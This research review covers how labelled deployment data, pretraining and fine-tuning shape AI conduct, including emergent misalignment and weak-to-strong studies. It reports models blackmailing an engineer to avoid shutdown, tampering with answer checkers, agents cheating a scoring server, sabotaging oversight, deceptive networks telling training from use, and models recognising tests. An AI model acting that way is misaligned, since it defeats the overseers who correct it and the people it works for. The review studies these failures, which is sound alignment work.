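The algorithms behind these guarantees keep track of many candidate policies, which can take an impossible amount of computation. In the 2024 paper, even if each input is a single number and the VC dimension is only 10, the list of candidates for 100 million decisions could contain up to about 10⁶⁹ policies, whereas SGD produces one network. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, Hubinger argued that with basically any amount of computing power, developers would rather run something more efficient, like SGD, than a method that looks Bayesian. If so, the method with the guarantee would not be competitive.

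The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that any effective learning method must approximate a Bayesian one, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Researchers would still have to prove this for a particular method and add a rule for when to ask, but she saw no sharp divide that ruled this out for SGD. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but thought it was more like picking the single most probable model. The learner in the paper needs several probable models to detect when their predictions differ.

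Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. This is a serious problem for the scheme because, if every network learned the snow rule, they would all agree about a husky on grass, and the system would give the wrong answer without asking anyone.

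Kosoy also proposed training a network on a huge variety of artificial environments to predict only when it has good reason to be confident. It would get a reward of zero for asking for help, a small positive reward for an accurate prediction, and a large penalty for giving an outcome far too much probability. In one version, a perfect prediction might earn a reward of 0.1, while giving 50 per cent to an outcome whose true probability is 10 per cent would bring a penalty of about 3.5. Developers could compare the network's score with the best possible score before using it on real tasks.

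Hubinger doubted that such training could produce a competitive system without a lot of real-world data, which would let a deceptive network tell training from use, as in the RSA-2048 example. Kosoy responded that this could not happen if the real environment was effectively another draw from the same source as the artificial ones, which is what realisability means in her proposal. She concluded that Hubinger's objection was really to realisability and had little to do with the difference between SGD and Bayesian methods. Hubinger agreed that realisability was the difficulty if she defined it that way, but seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice. Cohen and colleagues had themselves called it infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

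## Experiments on how far pretraining replaces labels

The theory of exchanging old labels for new ones leaves out most of what a language model learns in pretraining. A pretrained model may need thousands of labels for a task, or only a few to show which of its existing skills people want. Researchers have measured this for capability and instruction following, but honesty and restraint may carry over differently.

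### How much data pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch and others had already pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained network, they worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict code equally well. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it closely followed the formula

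D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python in fine-tuning and N is roughly the number of weights in the network. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a network with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives a D_T of 142 million characters, or about 475 times the fine-tuning data. The multiple in the paper's own graph is nearer 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only about half and the multiple drops to 72, so pretraining saves proportionally more data when there is less Python to fine-tune on.

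When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the formula gives a multiple of about 1,800 for the same case. Hernandez and colleagues still considered the gain modest, and concluded that developers should train on the data they care about if they can. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest networks performed worse when pretrained than when trained from scratch.

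These multiples don't apply directly to human labels, because a network can learn to predict Python without them. But the paper suggests a test that would also work for labels. A developer can fine-tune on 1 per cent and then 10 per cent of the data it already has, and use the improvement between the two to decide whether to buy more.

Later work supports the general pattern. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) also reports that pretraining helps fine-tuning most when data is scarce. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that on several image tasks the amount of pretraining data mattered most, followed by model size, while fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect. However, *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that pretraining strengthens some abilities much more than others. Targeted fine-tuning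 could even out these differences, but it did not remove some limits of the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

### The labels behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 training prompts and ranked the model's outputs on 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs, which makes 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons to learn from. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

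Training InstructGPT took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training it on the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.1 per cent as much, and training the final InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6 per cent as much. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

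Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so this was training on labelled deployment inputs, added to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a cheaper source of data, fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, both versions did slightly worse than the model trained only on the contractors' answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent of the time. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests. About 57 per cent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Even with GPT-3's pretraining, 13,000 labels on the kinds of request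 customers made improved performance on their prompts more than a million examples drawn largely from other kinds of task.

The labels also changed how the model responded to requests unlike those in its fine-tuning data. More than 96 per cent of that data was in English, but InstructGPT could follow an instruction in French to write a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with more ideas for stories. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code, which was rare in the fine-tuning data too. GPT-3 could do both tasks with more careful prompting, which suggests that it had learned French and Python in pretraining, and that the labels mostly taught InstructGPT to carry out requests.

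This evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues give examples but no success rates. They picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, the answer about code was not quite right, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. InstructGPT also failed to generalise in some ways. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

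Newer models seem to need even fewer labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the questions itself. ICM searches for the set of answers that are most likely together, according to the model, and then trains the model on them. On Alpaca, a test of how well models judge responses to instructions, this did substantially better than training on preferences from crowdworkers. It also worked better with more capable pretrained models. The researchers thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment on other datasets to make sure that they hadn't trained on the correct labels by accident.

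*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several methods of this kind have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It describes the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised. The information still came from people, who wrote the text that the model was pretrained on.

InstructGPT's transfer to other languages is harder to confirm, because the closest recent test concerns a different skill. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models to carry out procedures such as planning, then tested them on the same procedures in another form. This training barely helped and sometimes did harm, although two-stage training helped significantly. A model may therefore recognise a request in an unfamiliar form but be unable to apply what it has just learned.

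### Easy labels for hard questions

If labels mainly bring out what a model already knows, a developer might get away with labelling only the questions that people find easy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school and college science, general knowledge and school mathematics. They trained a model on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. For comparison, they also tested the model after training on hard questions and with no training on the task. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered,

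(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is a score on the hard questions. If the model scores 50 per cent with no training, 60 after hard labels and 58 after easy ones, the easy labels have recovered 80 per cent of the gap.

With eight or ten easy worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. This held for six measures of how hard a question is for people, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on everything except the school mathematics. Recovery fell when the examples were far easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 per cent of the gap, and third-grade examples 57 per cent.

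Hase and colleagues argue that easy labels can be a better buy than hard ones, which tend to cost more and contain more mistakes. When they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much, easy labels usually gave better results on hard questions for the same money. When they assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often, easy labels gave better results once the error rates reached 10 per cent for easy labels and 20 per cent for hard ones.

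These ratios are assumptions. Hase and colleagues support the cost ratio by pointing out that one of their datasets has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but these counts don't show how long either kind takes to label. They support the error ratio better, citing estimates that experts get about 10 per cent of questions wrong on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at least 28 per cent on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

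Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) later reported much less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of models on six datasets to estimate how difficult each question is for language models. They then sorted each dataset's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 14 billion weights. Training mostly helped with questions of similar difficulty. As the difference in difficulty grew, the gains shrank, and some models ended up worse than they had been before the training.

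Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated transfer because they sorted questions by how hard people find them. Human measures of difficulty correlated little with how hard the questions were for models, so a set that people called easy could contain many questions that models find hard. This explanation seems reasonable, but the human measures may matter more to a developer because they better predict what a label costs. A question that is easy for people and hard for models is especially worth labelling because the label is cheap.

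The two studies also measure different things. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over a model not trained on the labels, and don't test a model on the difficulty level it trained on. So where training on easy labels barely improved results on hard questions, training on hard labels might not have helped much either. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any level gave almost no gain on the others. The models had also already been through instruction training, which may have left less ability for the labels to bring out.

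The training method probably matters too. In the work on procedures, training on easy cases improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning worked best. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned from a teacher model's judgements of their own answers to mathematics problems. Those trained only on very easy or very hard problems improved, but generally performed worse than those trained on a varied mixture.

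On this evidence, the result from 2024 holds only partly for newer models. Easy labels still help with harder questions of the same kind, but relying on them alone is risky, particularly when the questions are much harder. A developer would do better to label mostly easy questions and some from each harder level, which would also show how hard questions can get before the easy labels stop helping.

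### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Labellers can also give answers to hard questions that are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human labellers. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model then trained on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the performance gap recovered,

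(Student − Weak) / (Ceiling − Weak),

where Weak is the small model's score, Student is the score of the larger model that it taught, and Ceiling is what the larger model scores after training on correct labels. If these are 60, 75 and 90 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
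|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
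| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT's responses | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though most students remained far from the ceiling |

The last row matters most for RLHF because its task is the one a reward model performs. If people can supervise a much more capable model only as well as the small models did here, that model will fail to learn most of what it could about good responses. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

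The students also learned to copy their supervisors' mistakes. When students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have improved recovery by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues don't count this as a valid method, because finding the peak requires correct labels. But a developer who has a small number of careful labels could use them to decide when to stop, while training mostly on cheap ones.

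A high recovery figure can make weak labels look more useful than they are, because it compares the student with its supervisor. Hase and colleagues compare their models with a large model not trained on the task, since it may already do much better than a small model that was. Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, their largest models did nearly as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. On those tasks, the student might have closed some of the gap with almost no labels.

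Later experiments found the same effect in newer models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the supervisor was close to the student in size, as Burns and colleagues found with chess. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the effect depends on pretraining, using a simplified mathematical model of how networks learn. It tests this on hundreds of partly trained language models, mainly on judging whether responses are helpful and harmless.

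The highest figure comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which describes an experiment with two small Qwen models on a chat dataset. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents could use a server that scored their attempts, so correct labels guided the search for a method even though the student never trained on them. Anthropic reports that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat, and warns about overfitting to the score. According to The Decoder's headline, the results vanished in production. Newer models can therefore recover far more of the gap on a particular dataset, but nobody has shown that the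 method still works where there are no correct labels to select it with.

### When pretraining doesn't contain the answer

Nearly all these experiments use questions that people have already answered, because researchers need correct answers to score the models. This favours pretraining. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that their test questions appeared in the models' pretraining data, so some of the apparent transfer may be memorisation. Even if the exact questions were absent, the data surely included textbooks on the same subjects. Burns and colleagues were similarly concerned that human-level performance may be unusually easy to elicit from their models, which had pretrained on a great deal of human-level work. Knowledge beyond what people have written down might be harder to elicit.

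Sometimes the missing information is something people know but haven't published, such as a company's own coding rules. Either a label or an instruction can supply it. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a small model to find violations of coding rules, using 50,000 easy examples with the relevant rule written in each prompt. The training improved its performance on rules whose violations are harder to detect. When the same examples came with only a general request to find problems with the code, the model scored zero on the hard rules under strict marking. The labels had taught the model to apply a written rule, so it could use new rules without new labels as long as someone wrote them down.

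For other questions, nobody has the answer. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems, where people cannot reliably produce correct labels however much effort they spend. Nobody yet knows the answers to the company's questions about the coming decade either. The forecasters' labels can still help check whether the model reasons as well as informed people do, even if nobody can yet tell whether its forecasts are right.

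Methods that train without labels, or with labels only for easy examples, may give no sign that they have reached such questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested these methods and found that they were often overconfident on questions about values, which the paper uses as examples of tasks with no correct answer. They also did worse when the data had a conspicuous feature other than truth that the model could learn instead, like the snow in the husky photographs. Combining several models helped with some of these features but didn't fully solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have made such methods look better than they are, because the datasets were unusually clean. In real use, there may be no correct labels to reveal a failure.

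## Experiments on whether trained conduct carries over to new situations

A model may be able to do a task but not do it the way its developer wants. Developers want models to tell the truth, follow instructions and avoid causing harm, including on inputs that nobody has labelled. They can train on labelled deployment inputs to try to secure this conduct. Researchers can test how necessary that training is by training a model to behave this way on one kind of input and then checking how it behaves on another.

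### Reward models that learned a character

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 tests of whether a reward model's training carries over to new situations. Each test trains the model on a source dataset and evaluates it on a different target dataset. The model reads an instruction and two responses, and picks the response that better follows the instruction, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

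At first the results looked good. After training on Python programming problems, the model judged answers about US history with 84 per cent accuracy. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it scored 75 per cent on much harder ones.

Other target datasets tested for particular faults, and the models often failed on them. One example, simplified, is an instruction to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when instructed to give inaccurate ones, and favoured common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognise a kind of character that is common in internet text. This character is usually helpful, which explains the good results on history, but it would also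 disobey an instruction for money.

The trained model often made the same choices as a much cruder rule, which picks the response to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. Its choices matched the rule's on 70 per cent of the target examples, but matched the correct answers on only 66 per cent. Larger models generalised better to unrelated subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose faults.

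Clymer and colleagues tried seven ways of tuning the model on the 15 hardest tests. The best method used the model's internal activity, but was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than this method when training and test data came from the same source (94 per cent against 86), so a developer who compared the two on held-back training data would have picked the one that generalised worse. Tests on small models might be more useful, because a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy across the 69 tests correlated at 0.95 with the 30-billion-parameter model's.

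Clymer and colleagues also mixed in labels from the target dataset, which is a very small-scale version of training on labelled deployment inputs. On most of the shifts they examined, having just 6 target examples among the 650 used for training completely changed how the model generalised. Accuracy rose sharply on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

This didn't work when the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the target dataset. The model kept preferring short responses even when 65 of the 650 examples contradicted that rule. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorised the exceptions. Hanneke and Kpotufe's warning about pooling seems to apply here. Clymer and colleagues found that training on target examples alone usually worked better than mixing in source data.

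Labelling inputs from the target would therefore have fixed most of these failures with very little effort, as long as the developer had suitable inputs. Few users offer a model money to disobey, so a random sample of real requests might not include any such offers. Someone would have to anticipate the problem and write examples.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can learn a much broader lesson from bad data than its developer intended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

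Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They tested each model on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are also harder to find in a dataset.

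Prior safety training did little to reduce misalignment in GPT-4o. A version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, although the safety-trained version became less misaligned than the one without safety training.

To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o probably learned to represent such characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad car advice would then make the model act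 more like one of them, because that makes the bad advice more likely, and its behaviour in other situations would change too.

#### How much bad data it takes

In a dataset of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took about three-quarters. A much smaller share may be enough if later training rewards the bad habit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the program that checked the answers. Models learned to tamper when 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed it. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it beyond the puzzles.

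Surprisingly little data repaired the misalignment of a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. When Wang and colleagues trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original task, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent. However, after longer training, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

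#### Preventing the spread

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, largely prevented unwanted traits from carrying over to new situations, without new labels. Before each training example, they put an instruction to show the trait they didn't want the model to keep, and they removed the instruction when they used the model. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals.

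The idea is that the instruction already makes the model more likely to produce Spanish, so training changes its general behaviour less. Tan and colleagues applied this to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, telling the models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants. This almost completely removed the broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any fault had no such effect.

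Inoculation takes little effort, but the developer needs some idea of what is wrong with the data. It also does not remove the misalignment entirely. When Tan and colleagues told an inoculated model that it writes insecure code, the model could still show broad misalignment, although that instruction had not appeared in its training.

#### Whether labels would have caught it

A developer who checked ordinary conversations would have a good chance of noticing severe emergent misalignment. If a model gives malicious answers to 10 per cent of requests, 30 random checks will find at least one about 96 per cent of the time. The 44 test prompts were more likely than most requests to draw malicious answers, so the rate in real use would probably be lower and the developer would need more checks. But a few hundred checks would take little work, and repairing the model needs only a similar number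 of good examples.

Milder forms are harder to catch. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on the 44 prompts but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests, so the problem might not have been noticeable in ordinary conversations.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment caused by narrow training is broad but uneven across questions. Using the model's internal activity before that training, the researchers could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. If that holds up, a developer could concentrate labels on those questions. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no version of the model that fitted the data equally well without becoming misaligned.

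### From conversation to action

Developers have trained models on conversations for years, but people increasingly use them as agents that send emails, run programs and change files. This is a distribution shift, and good conduct in conversation doesn't reliably carry over to agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

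*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that models refuse harmful requests in text while carrying them out through tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Stronger safety instructions made models refuse more often in text, but in one comparison they made no significant difference to the safety of the tool calls in any of six models. The paper suggests that writing text and choosing tools may be partly separate processes inside the model, and that developers need to train both. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found refusals in text alongside prohibited actions. A developer who labelled only the text would have marked such responses as safe.

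Labelling agents' actions would be a direct remedy, because users send agents harmful requests and reviewers can inspect the resulting commands. Some newer methods do this. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, which turns failures from the current version of the agent into corrected training examples and filters them so that the agent becomes safer without refusing too many harmless requests. Most of this work uses tools with clearly defined commands, though, and unsafe actions are harder to identify when an agent operates a whole computer.

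Labels on a few kinds of task may not be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that learned from a safe teacher with models that learned from a teacher that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks, apparently because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For example, deleting a file is fine if the user asked for a clean-up, but disastrous if it's the only copy of their accounts. This favours taking labels from across D\*, although the paper suggests that better ways of representing tasks and safety requirements may make the problem simpler.

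### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic had a serious case of this problem with Claude 4. In a fictional scenario, the model handled a company's email and learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmailed the engineer, as did other companies' models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains what Anthropic tried in response.

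They blame gaps in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think Claude took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. It behaved better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness also improved its conduct, which counts against the theory that the training had been rewarding blackmail.

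The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, kept the transcripts in which it didn't use those means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

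| Additional training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows both contain good behaviour on almost the same kind of input as the test, but the better responses explain why the unethical option would be wrong, while the others just ignore it. A label that records only which action to take may therefore leave out much of what the model needs to learn. The cheapest deployment labels, such as a reviewer's tick or cross, have this limitation.

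The data in the last row looks much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice in conversation, without acting or using tools. Training on this data worked as well as training on the 85-million-token set, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of Claude's conduct, where training on dilemmas similar to the test brought little improvement.

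Something similar happened with released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas, so the training had improved its test results more than its behaviour in general.

The advice data took little human labour because Claude wrote it. Claude drafted a problem and an answer, then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent. These are amplified labels in the sense that an AI system replaces a human judge, although people wrote the constitution it applies.

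#### What this says about deployment labels

In Kutasov and colleagues' comparison, training on near copies of the test did worse than training on something quite different. The near copies were a narrow set of invented dilemmas, and a random sample of what Claude's users ask would be far more varied, so the result isn't strong evidence against labelling deployment inputs. It does suggest that labels on one small part of D\* may not improve conduct in the rest, which is a good reason to sample from all of it.

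A random sample of sessions, however, would hardly ever contain a chance to blackmail an engineer. If such a chance arises once in ten million sessions, a developer who labels 10,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one. The broad, cheap data prevented this failure, which deployment labels probably would not have done directly. Labels on ordinary agentic work might still have helped by teaching Claude how to behave when it has tools, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this.

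A related experiment suggests that even crude variety helps. Researchers took conversations from the existing safety training, added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task, and made the developer's instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations improved conduct in the blackmail tests slightly faster than training on the original conversations alone.

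### Teaching the principles first

Besides teaching a model principles through examples of advice about dilemmas, a developer can train it on text that describes the principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. In their largest version, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

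Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that training a model on explanatory documents before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the same examples. They wanted a model to prefer affordable things, but fine-tuned it only on conversations about cheese, in which it preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The same preferences could also reflect a liking for American things. Before this fine-tuning, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

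This is the husky problem again, and the documents serve a similar purpose to z in learning the prior. But here the network reads the text itself and nobody labels D\*, so the developer has to trust the network to apply the principles properly.

Li and colleagues then tried this on a similar test, in which an AI agent handles a company's email and learns it may be replaced. They wrote a document on how a model should think about its own replacement and trained two Qwen models on a large set of texts discussing that document. After that, they fine-tuned the models on short conversations that showed the right attitude. The table gives the rates of misaligned behaviour.

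| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Reading about the principles, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The method in the middle row follows the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It worked fairly well on the newer model and poorly on the older one.

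Li and colleagues also found that without the reading, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations to get similar results, and Qwen3 needed 10 to 60 times as many, depending on whether the conversations included reasoning. But the advantage of reading first may shrink with enough data, since Qwen3 got close to zero with or without the reading when trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning.

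The content of the principles matters too. When the document listed only rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm, and Qwen2.5 did so in 20 per cent of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut that to 2 per cent. Adding more detailed rules instead, to the same total length, cut it to 12 per cent. This fits the finding on Claude that reasons carry over better than bare instructions, although more detailed rules also improved conduct overall.

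### Changing what a model expects of AI

If models learn bad characters from pretraining text, a developer could try to change the text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of those characters in four open models. Strengthening a single internal feature caused misalignment in up to 62 per cent of a model's responses. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

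In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary web text plus AI-written documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

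They then described a situation to each base model and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions resembled situations in the AI-written documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
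| Ordinary web | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement carried over fully to questions without matching documents, but the added bad examples had no effect on answers to those questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any text about such dilemmas learns little about how to handle them.

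All the models then went through the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The fine-tuning included 150,000 safety examples, but these mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users rather than an AI's own goals, so more relevant fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

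A developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining to get most of this benefit. After fine-tuning, 15.2 per cent of choices were misaligned when the documents were added only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were included throughout. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47, but Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much of the drop was due to chance.

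The effect is large, but the test is very different from deployment. Each question offers two choices, so a model that picked at random would give the misaligned answer half the time. The ordinary model's 45 per cent may therefore partly reflect a lack of preference rather than a settled tendency to misbehave. The models were also too weak to test as agents. The reading gave no protection against emergent misalignment, which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had already found in realistic training, so a model that starts with a good character still needs good data afterwards.

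### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in use. Kutasov and colleagues partly addressed this by using models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. But a model can recognise an artificial situation without having read about it. If Claude took the scenario for a story, its blackmail rate may reflect how it writes fiction more than what it would do in a real company. The low rates after training could be misleading for the same reason, because a model might have learned how a well-behaved AI acts in stories, or how to act when it suspects a test.

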